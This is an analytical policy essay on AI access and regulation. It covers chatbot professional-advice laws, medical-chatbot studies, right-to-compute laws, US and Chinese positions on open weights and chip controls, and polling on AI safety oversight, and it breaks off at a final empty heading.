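In the purpose clause of *Public Act 104-0054*, the Illinois General Assembly promises to respect people's access to community-based and faith-based support. Illinois therefore accepts that people can get useful help from someone without a license, such as a pastor, and objects specifically to software in the therapist's role.

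A New York bill would make chatbot owners liable for damage their chatbots cause when they impersonate certain licensed professionals. It went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* notes that owners could not escape liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human. The bill's stated rationale is that only human professionals should provide professional advice.

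That goes well beyond impersonation. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) agrees that a chatbot that invents a bar number and gives harmful advice is a real consumer problem, but objects that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends and unauthorized practice begins. A cautious company might respond by refusing to explain an eviction notice. A law against falsely claiming to hold a license would protect poor users from fraud while still letting them get that explanation.

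### What happens when lay people ask for medical advice

Whether such laws hurt the poor depends on how well chatbots serve people who have no professional to ask. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the most direct test, a randomized trial with nearly 1,300 participants. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or go to the hospital. Some used a language model, and a control group used online searches or their own judgment.

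The people who used a language model made no better decisions than the control group. Yet when researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified the conditions in 94.9 percent of cases, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. When lay people asked the questions, the figure fell to 34.5 percent. Users often didn't know which details to mention, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and people struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

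This result counts against the claim that chatbots are a lifeline for the poor. People who can't afford a doctor will probably search the web or guess, and the chatbots did no better than that. But the result also counts against a ban, since the trial found no advantage in sending people back to a search engine. The evidence is limited because the participants were imagining an illness and the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old.

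Newer evidence suggests that better design can fix part of the problem. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant based on Google's Gemini with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. Users were randomly assigned to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before settling on possible diagnoses. Those four were on average 27.57 percent more accurate than the user-led version.

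The researchers then had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of possible diagnoses. Other clinicians, who didn't know who had written each list, compared the lists with the diagnosis the user had reported from a real medical visit. The odds that a list contained the right diagnosis were 2.56 times as high for the AI as for the clinicians.

The clinicians could not examine the patient or ask their own questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI beats a doctor's visit. The study also had no group without AI, and it measured whether the list was right, not whether the user then acted sensibly, which is a step where the Oxford trial suggests people can go wrong. Still, an assistant that asks good questions addresses one of the main failures the Oxford team found. Most of the study's researchers worked for Google, which could put such an interview into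 products many people already use.

Chatbots still give bad medical answers often enough to worry about. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated 888 answers from four public chatbots. They judged 5 percent of Claude's answers unsafe, and 13 percent of GPT-4o's and Llama's. They did not rate what patients would have found on the web, so the study shows a danger but not whether chatbots add to it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found that studies of self-diagnosis mostly asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did.

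Therabot did better than a waiting list, which is relevant to poor people because many of them would otherwise be waiting too. But a company that sells an ordinary chatbot as a therapist might not supervise it as closely. The Illinois law treats both products as a problem because neither is a licensed human. A better rule would depend on how a product performs with the people who will use it. The Oxford study's senior author, Adam Mahdi, compares such testing to clinical trials for new medicines. Opponents of credential requirements have good reason to accept this rule, because a chatbot could pass the test without a license.

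### Attacks on safety experts from the right and the left

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which names "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" as an enemy. He describes such experts as unelected, unaccountable and insulated from the consequences of their ideas. He also says that a long campaign against technology has used names such as "existential risk" and "trust and safety," and that any slowing of AI will cost lives.

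Andreessen has a point about accountability. A safety expert who wrongly delays a useful medical model rarely faces consequences for the mistake, and the patients who would have benefited don't know that it would have helped them. But an investor who wrongly speeds up a dangerous model can also leave others to bear most of the damage. Andreessen's label for the experts doesn't help anyone decide which mistake is more likely.

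Critics on the left describe the experts as part of a wealthy and narrow movement. In a 2022 essay for Wired, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, was steering AI research toward speculative dangers with the help of technology billionaires. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics feared these advisers would distract lawmakers from harms such as biased software.

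This criticism is stronger than Andreessen's because it shows how money could distort policy even if every researcher is honest. Someone who pays for a hundred studies of engineered viruses and none of unfair hiring software will get a distorted picture of AI's harms, though each study may be correct. The remedy is to pay for the missing studies, since discarding the virus studies would make the picture worse.

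Both attacks are also hard to sustain because the people who issue the warnings have such different credentials. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, has a Nobel Prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety and shares this fear, never attended high school. Someone could dismiss Hinton out of distrust for credentials, or Yudkowsky for lacking them, without examining the claim they both make.

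### When standing and funding matter

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making Mythos Preview sound powerful, and Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He then checked one of the company's claims himself, which didn't require being an OpenBSD developer. He looked in the project's public records and found a March 2026 fix that matched the company's description, surrounded by 27-year-old code.

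Anthropic also made some of its other claims checkable later. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from a longer document. Anyone who later gets the document can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written it by April. This proves that the company knew about the flaw by then, but not how serious the flaw was.

Funding matters more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and an expert who has seen secret test results warns about it. If the expert warns about 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of harmless ones, the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25 percent. If the expert's funder likes alarming results and the expert warns about 60 percent of harmless models instead, the estimate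 should rise only to about 14 percent. If the expert warns about dangerous and harmless models equally often, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

If someone who warns about a model turns out to have a conflict of interest, that can be a reason to disregard the warning, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. Likewise, a company's wish to sell a model can be a reason to disregard its reassurances, but it doesn't make the model more likely to be dangerous.

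Long-range forecasts are the hardest case, because nobody can check them in time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters," people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median answer was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Some of their shorter-range predictions can now be checked. AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given an 8.6 percent chance of happening by 2025 and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

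Specialist knowledge helped in predicting AI's mathematical ability, though both groups were badly wrong. This result gives weaker support to the specialists' view of extinction risk, since some of them probably entered the field because they were already afraid, and predicting AI's mathematical ability is different from predicting what AI will do to people.

Even an expert with a perfect record would have no special authority over how much risk is worth taking. Experts can estimate how many attackers a filter stops and how many biologists it interrupts, but people without credentials can reasonably disagree about whether that tradeoff is fair.

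## Who makes these arguments: left, right and governments abroad

On September 15, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, spoke at the same event in Washington to demand safeguards on AI. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both men accused AI companies of amassing vast power. Many opponents of new restrictions make the same accusation. David Sacks calls the leading closed labs a duopoly, and so do Lambert and Xu, who want more open models.

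These speakers mostly disagree about who should gain the power that the companies lose. Sanders has proposed a 50 percent public stake in frontier labs. Bannon wants the president to act, and Lambert and Xu want start-ups and universities to have alternatives. The main positions in American politics are:

| Speaker | Measure opposed | Argument | What the speaker would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of "right to compute" laws | State permits and tests for computing and AI | Property, free speech, no need for permission | Laws against fraud, deepfakes and other harmful conduct |
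| Vice President JD Vance | "Excessive" regulation, especially in Europe | Safety rules help large incumbents; adults can judge for themselves | Protection of children; controls on adversaries |
| Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon | A ban on state AI laws | Technology companies already have too much power | Required federal tests (Hawley); executive action (Bannon) |
| Lina Khan, former antitrust official | Protection of dominant firms from rivals | Open models lower barriers to entry | Strict enforcement of existing law |
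| Center for Democracy & Technology | Broad limits on open weights | Openness supports research, competition and free expression | Limits tied to evidence of added risk; rules on harmful uses |
| Mozilla | Rules that only large closed firms can meet | Openness aids competition and scrutiny | Binding rules that suit open projects; public purchasing |
| AI Now Institute | Self-regulation by the industry | Openness alone leaves power with cloud and chip firms | Proof of safety before release; structural limits on large firms |

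### Right-to-compute laws

Libertarians have put their version of the argument into law. In April 2025 Montana enacted the *Right to Compute Act*, which treats owning and using "computational resources" as part of the state's constitutional rights to property and free expression. The term covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. State and local authorities may restrict lawful private use of these resources only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest."

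This is essentially strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Suppose that a Montana city required a permit to run a large open model. A judge would have to ask:

1. Does the permit restrict an owner's ordinary, lawful use of the model?
2. Does the city have an interest of the highest order in protecting the public?
3. Has the city shown that the permit is necessary?
4. Could a less restrictive measure achieve the same thing?

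A city trying to prevent fraud would probably lose, because it could punish the fraudsters instead. It would have a better case for trying to prevent biological weapons, since punishment after an attack comes too late. The legislature named fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers as examples of compelling interests. It didn't mention weapons, but the list isn't exhaustive.

The Act restricts only state and local government and does not override federal law, so it does less than its name suggests. Anthropic could still refuse to sell Mythos to someone in Montana, and the federal government could still require a license for a model or ban it there. The Act most benefits people who already own a computer and have a model to run on it.

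Legislators also weakened the bill's main safety duty. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still shows an earlier title, "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure." In the final version, operators of such infrastructure only have to write a risk management policy, and only after they put the AI system into service.

Supporters want other states to follow. In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault argue that researchers and entrepreneurs should not need a "permission slip" from the government. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) praises a bill that "flips that burden onto the government" and targets illegal conduct instead of the tool. ALEC Action is affiliated with the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model bills. The Center for Data Innovation's *How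 Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) also argues that expansive rules widen the gap between people who have advanced AI tools and people who don't.

New Hampshire's House approved the bill unanimously, but it was sent to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) describes similar bills in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. A critic quoted there, Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, says her right to compute ends where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting minors or shielding older people from scams.

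Montana's law already allows for both of her examples. She actually disagrees with its supporters about how good a reason the government needs. American courts uphold most economic rules if the government has a "legitimate" interest and a rational means of pursuing it, while a "compelling" interest is much harder to show. Supporters of the right to compute want courts to apply the harder test to AI rules even when those rules don't affect speech.

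### Vance in Paris

Vance gave the best-known version of the right's case at the AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*).

JD Vance used all three families of argument against safety measures. On access, he said that restricting AI now would paralyze a promising technology and unfairly benefit established companies. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025) also has him saying that Europe's privacy law burdens small firms with endless legal costs, and that some have blocked European users. On paternalism, he says in a recording on Dailymotion that "we can trust our people to think." He accepted protecting children from online predators but not keeping adults from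 opinions that a government considers misinformation.

His point about credentials was milder. He told leaders that when "a massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, they should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a good question about any rule, but it can't settle whether a rule is justified, because a rule can benefit both, and large American companies were also lobbying against safety rules.

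The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation," the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without asking first. But Vance wanted looser rules for American companies in Europe and tighter ones for some foreigners seeking American technology. He promised to keep AI and chip technology from adversaries, and warned other countries against cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian states.

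### The AI Action Plan and its limits

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made open models part of official policy. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) quotes the plan as saying that America needs leading open models "founded on American values." The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models. It recommended cheaper computing power for start-ups and researchers, but did not ask federal agencies to use open models.

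AEI, a conservative think tank, called the Trump AI plan's support for open models one of the most striking departures from the Biden administration. The policy changed less than that suggests, since Biden's Commerce Department had already declined to restrict open weights in 2024. The plan differed in its enthusiasm for open models and its reason for promoting them. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. The plan responded with its own argument about competition with China, that American open models could become the world's standard.

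An argument from national advantage protects openness only while officials think openness serves the nation. Eleven months later, the same administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, and after Kimi K3's release it considered measures against Chinese open models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) quotes its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying sanctions were "on the table."

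Sacks has been more consistent. After K3 appeared, he told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture." He said he would accept addressing risks "in a targeted way," but did not specify which risks or how. Almost anyone could agree to that and still disagree about whether testing a new model counts as targeted.

### Populists who want rules

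Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, shares Vance's distrust of large technology companies but wants the government to control them. He supports almost every kind of restriction on access that right-to-compute supporters oppose. In 2023 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, questioned Meta about the leak of its first LLaMA model. In 2025 they proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to take part in tests run by the Energy Department before releasing a model, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Hawley has also proposed barring AI companions for minors and cutting off trade in AI technology with China.

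Bannon was among the populists who fought the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. By September 2026 he had sided with Sanders against Trump on AI, according to the headline of WHRO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026). But Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, describe the two men's policy proposals as far apart. Shepard and Birnbaum report that Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon prefers an executive order because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while."

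An order would be faster, but it could also concentrate power in the presidency, and populists who fear unaccountable companies have some reason to fear that too. The June 2026 directive cited a security concern, but Anthropic said officials gave it no specific details before it had to withdraw two models from everyone.

### Access and binding rules on the left

Many on the left want both open models and strict regulation. Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, told start-ups in 2024 that open-weight models could promote competition. That year the agency also investigated Microsoft, Amazon and Google's large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. After the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025, she argued in the New York Times against shielding America's technology giants from competition in the name of national security.

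Khan favored both openness and law enforcement, and insisted that existing laws have no exemption for AI. In 2023, FTC staff warned that a company might publish its technology to attract users and developers, then close it once they depended on it. Khan's position drew some support on the right. As a senator, Vance praised her work, and in 2024 he recommended open source as a remedy for political bias in AI.

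Civil-liberties groups distinguish between owning a tool and using it on someone else. The Center for Democracy & Technology joined Mozilla and others in a March 2024 letter urging the Commerce Department to protect open models. Other groups, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, have long sought limits on face recognition. Montana's Act makes it harder to protect open models while also limiting face recognition. If a city there banned landlords from screening tenants with face recognition, a landlord could argue that the ban restricted a lawful private use of software, and the city would need a compelling reason for it. A ban on police use would be easier to defend, because the Act protects only private use.

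Mozilla was among the groups that had asked the US government for more support for open source. In 2023 its president, Mark Surman, proposed that the government require open source in its own purchases, so that public money would produce software the public could reuse. This would widen access without removing any safety rules. Closed developers would lose some federal business, which may help explain why the proposal is less popular than general praise for openness.

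The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, is more skeptical of openness. Sarah Myers West, one of its directors, co-wrote the 2023 paper arguing that open AI can strengthen the firms that supply chips and cloud services. The same year, AI Now and two other groups proposed requiring companies to prove that their systems are not harmful. Right-to-compute supporters instead want the government to have to prove that a restriction is needed.

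This choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose developers want to release 20 models, and tests show that 10 are harmless and 2 are dangerous but are inconclusive for the other 8. The public gets 18 models if the government has to prove danger, and 10 if developers have to prove safety. Libertarians can fairly object that a developer may never be able to prove safety. AI Now's supporters can answer that if one of the 8 uncertain models turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall it after an open release.

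### China's offer and the New Delhi summit

Governments apply the argument from access to whole countries. At the time of the Paris summit, China criticized Western limits on access to AI and said that open source benefits everyone (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). That July, Chinese Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In November, President Xi Jinping called for making AI a public good for the international community, and in 2026 he endorsed open source.

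Sharma notes that China's rhetoric is accompanied by an action plan that offers AI training and assistance to developing countries, and by a new international AI organization headquartered in Shanghai. Within China, however, companies must pass a security assessment and register a public-facing AI service before launch, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. More than 700 generative models had completed the registration by the end of 2025. Beijing therefore runs something close to a licensing system for services, with political censorship among its purposes, while it criticizes American restrictions as barriers to access. This doesn't make the criticism wrong, but it shows that a country can have both pre-release review and a fast-moving AI industry.

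In February 2026 India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi. One working group covered "democratizing AI resources" such as computing power and data, and participants produced a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. "Democratic" here meant widely shared among countries and had little to do with voters. India had a practical grievance, because a rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have capped purchases of advanced chips by India and most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. In New Delhi the American delegation promoted exports of American AI and rejected global governance of the technology, so it could support wider access without accepting shared rules.

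### What poorer countries gain and what they risk

Open weights appeal to governments that can't afford to train their own models and don't want to depend on a foreign service. Sharma quotes a Malaysian view of Chinese open models as "something you can control." Once a ministry has the weights, no foreign supplier can switch them off.

She worries about everything else a country needs to run the models. She compares the spread of Chinese models to the earlier spread of Chinese telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without demanding that the country open its markets. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei, another Chinese supplier, to regain bargaining power.

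Leaving such a supplier can be expensive even for a rich country. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion. Sharma finds no publicly confirmed case in which China used a back door in Huawei equipment for state espionage. In her account, the power came from customers having to return to the same supplier.

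The argument is weaker for AI than for telephone equipment, as she partly concedes. Moving a Chinese model to American chips currently takes only days, and developers in Southeast Asia have deliberately built regional models on both Chinese and American ones. A country that can switch this easily is not very dependent on either country's models. The danger would grow if a country's engineers, software and adapted models all came to rely on one family of models, because keeping up would then require the next release from the same supplier.

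American companies could offer the same countries better terms, but Sharma thinks few are trying. She makes an exception for Nvidia, which helps governments build their own AI systems because it wants to sell chips. Its help could replace dependence on Chinese models with dependence on Nvidia.

### Sovereignty after the June order

The June 2026 directive gave foreign governments a concrete reason to fear depending on American services. Two days later, the city of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." Graylin and Rosenwasser report that even Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers around the world to use open weights to "control their fate."

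In Europe the order strengthened calls for technological sovereignty, the ability to run essential systems without another country's permission. France and Germany had already held a summit on this in Berlin in November 2025. Many Europeans who make this argument object to Washington's power over their access, not to regulation itself. The European Union gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, and its rules apply to European developers too. Vance also complains about foreign governments interfering with AI, but he means European regulators.

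A sovereign model protects a country fairly well against a sudden cutoff. It is less useful for gaining frontier abilities, since a country that adapts someone else's open model starts out behind the frontier and still has to find chips. A contract or treaty that guaranteed notice and a chance to appeal might do more for a hospital that already depends on an American service, though the US government has little reason to accept such limits.

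### Chips and Chinese weights

American controls on chip sales to China, which began in 2022, restrict the hardware needed to build and run AI models. Supporters say the controls keep military power from a rival. They also limit a Chinese start-up's access, however thoroughly its staff and purposes are vetted.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls failed, since Chinese models came closer to the frontier after the controls took effect. They also report that Chinese open models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over one year.

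Neither figure shows what would have happened without the controls. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, and many people who download a model never build anything with it. Moonshot's shortage of computing power after K3's launch suggests that chips were still scarce for Chinese labs. The controls may have slowed those labs but also encouraged them to publish their models, since other people could then run the models on their own computers when the labs lacked the capacity.

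China has also kept better hardware from its own developers, which is inconsistent with a commitment to the widest possible access. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it because it wanted to steer demand toward domestic chips.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which cut foreigners off from a hosted service. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

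The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would still need a license, though the process would be simpler. K3 would remain available, but officials might be able to delay or refuse permission for a successor. If Sharma is right that dependence comes from needing the next release, Beijing would keep the control that matters most, because the exemption covers only existing models, which it could not recall anyway.

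### Interest, ideology and changes of side

Commercial or national interest has been a better guide than ideology to the positions of companies and governments. Nvidia opposes limits on both chip sales and open weights, which its business explains more easily than any political philosophy does. Palantir works closely with the American government, yet it signed the July letter against premature restrictions (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Changes of side are stronger evidence of the role of interest, because a speaker's ideology seldom changes as quickly as its market position.

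| Speaker | Earlier position | Later position | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept its leading language models closed after GPT-2 | Published gpt-oss in August 2025 | DeepSeek's open model had become a serious rival |
| Meta | Called for open models in 2024 | Warned in 2025 that it would be careful about what it published | It was spending heavily to reach the frontier |
| Trump administration | Backed open models and fewer rules in 2025 | Restricted Anthropic and considered curbs on Chinese models in 2026 | Models could hack, and the best open ones were Chinese |
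| Chinese government | Promoted open source as a public good | Drafted licensing rules in October 2026 | Chinese models were close to the frontier |
| Anthropic | Warned in 2024 against overly prescriptive laws | Proposed binding tests in June 2026 | Its own models had become much better at hacking |

Meta and the Chinese government both favored openness while they were behind, and became more cautious as they caught up or spent heavily to do so. OpenAI became more open when a free rival threatened it. But models also became more dangerous over the same period, so sincere concern for safety would have led to some of the same changes. The table alone is not enough to distinguish that concern from competitive interest.

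Anthropic's position is the hardest to explain by commercial interest alone. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe its June proposal as a reversal, because its chief executive had earlier argued that American labs couldn't slow down unless China did too. Tests might hurt rivals that publish their model weights, but they would also let the government block Anthropic's own releases. The company kept supporting a legal power to block unsafe models even after officials had shut down two of its best models.

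Commercial interest explains the positions of politicians and advocates less well, because they often have no product to sell. Bannon, for example, had little obvious commercial reason to break with Trump over AI. Ideology helps predict whom they distrust. ALEC distrusts regulators, Sanders distrusts billionaires, and civil-liberties groups distrust both police and companies. But ideology doesn't reliably predict whether they will favor a restriction. Hawley and Vance disagree despite belonging to the same party, and Khan wants both open models and strict enforcement.

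If Chinese models overtook American ones, that would be a clearer test of whether national interest is the main influence on each government's position. If it is, the Chinese government would become stricter about publishing weights, and the US government would become more enthusiastic about openness again.

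## Whether wider access gives the public a say

Companies and politicians on both sides of these disputes claim to speak for ordinary people. Wider access lets more people use AI, but it doesn't give them influence over what companies build or release. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 had no part in Moonshot's decision to publish it, and a ChatGPT subscriber has no vote on what OpenAI releases.

### Why governance might come first

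Seger and colleagues, who distinguish the democratization of use, development, profits and governance, argue that governance takes precedence over the other three. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Wider access to AI can help people or harm them, so it is not good in itself.
2. Its value depends on whether it serves the interests and values of the people it affects.
3. The best way to find this out is a fair process in which those people have a say.
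4. If that process leads to a limit on access, the limit is the democratic outcome.

They add that anyone who calls a release "democratization" assumes the public would have chosen it. In their view, a democratic process aims for legitimacy, meaning that people accept the decision as fairly made and well considered, even if not everyone agrees with it.

The argument doesn't favor restrictions. A company that withholds a model can't appeal to step 4, because no public process told it to withhold the model. Critics can fairly say that closed laboratories and open developers both decide without asking the public. Anthropic picked the first users of Mythos Preview, and Moonshot decided on its own to publish K3. But publication also takes the choice away from future voters, because nobody can recall the weights.

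The argument is less clear about who counts as the public. K3 affects people in every country, but each legislature is accountable to voters in only one. If Americans had voted for the June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, the decision would have been democratic for Americans, but the foreigners who lost access would have had no say in it.

### Majorities, regulators and the freedom to run a model

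Majorities can be wrong and can mistreat people who disagree with them. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against "homogenizing democracy," which tries to discover the majority's values and then pushes minorities to go along with them. A majority might, for example, want every chatbot to refuse to criticize its religion. In a January 2026 survey by the free-speech group FIRE, 72 percent of American respondents had a similar concern, that AI regulation could be used to criminalize criticism of officials.

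Seger and colleagues can partly answer this, because they count constitutional protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes. Such protections limit what a majority may decide about AI, but they don't give the remaining decisions to a company.

Another objection is that regulators are not the public. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), 55 percent of the 1,800 registered voters surveyed in December 2025 had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. A safety rule may therefore be popular even though most people distrust whoever would enforce it.

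Supporters of open models also argue that running a model oneself is a freedom no vote can replace. Mozilla urges people to "be owners, not renters." Running her own copy gives a person far more control over how a chatbot treats her than a single vote in a national election does. This argument is persuasive for private uses, since no election should decide whether she may talk about her divorce with a model on her laptop. It is much weaker when a model can help its owner attack other people, who have freedoms too and never agreed to the risk.

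The strongest models need expensive chips, so many people also can't exercise this freedom with them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open-source AI won't even democratize access unless public institutions step in.

### Himmelreich's case against participation

The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

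- The demand rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't respond to a real need to make decisions about AI legitimate.
- It is redundant, since it overlaps with existing ways of governing.
- Participation takes a lot of time and money, which creates new injustices.
- It is morally shortsighted and can cause moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it.

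The objection about the burden of participation is plausible, since people with spare time or a financial stake are the most likely to take part. The redundancy claim looks weaker than it did in 2022. In late 2026 the United States still had no binding federal safety standards for frontier models, so existing institutions had left the main decisions to companies.

Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials that carry out public decisions. That position is compatible with Seger and colleagues' view that governance takes precedence, because an accountable agency could also limit access. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) answer skeptics more generally by identifying eight "traps," arguments against democratizing AI that seem plausible but, in their view, rest on misconceptions.

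### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 percent said too slowly. Another 27 percent said the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Those who said it was too fast included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

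The result barely changes when people can say they are unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said "too quickly" in February, almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll. Another 19 percent said "about the right pace," 2 percent said "too slowly," and 16 percent chose "not sure."

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want everyone to have access to it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults uses chatbots every day.

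Support for testing is also broad. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,690 adults in which 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80 percent supported federal authority to block a risky one. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes a late-September Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults in which 81 percent put safety ahead of innovation.

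The size of the majority depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favors AI safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. It recruited them from online panels that people choose to join. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports support for federal oversight of between 59 and 78 percent across eight questions, including these:

| What the question offered | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
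|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards, or no regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring companies to test the most powerful models before release | 71% | 13% |
| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% |
| Government experts testing advanced models before release | 59% | 23% |

The full wording of the questions in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) helps explain the range. The question that got 78 percent support described safeguards against bioweapons and loss of control, and gave no argument against them. The question that got 59 percent included critics' warning that testing could give the government too much influence over private companies. The question about the bill also included objections but got 71 percent, possibly because companies would do the testing under the bill, while the question that got 59 percent described tests by government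 experts.

Another question in the same survey was closer to the argument from access. Respondents chose between keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and letting developers innovate freely so that the public gets AI's benefits. Seventy-one percent chose the first goal and 17 percent chose the second. Because the question tied public benefit to developers' freedom, it doesn't show how people would weigh their own freedom to use a model.

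Mentioning China can also change poll results. In the Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advancement that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a similar preference among 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. But Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports that a September Politico poll found people split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. In the Politico poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

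These preferences may not be strong enough to decide many votes. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a group founded by Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Voters from both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future, but AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about.

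### Opinion on open models

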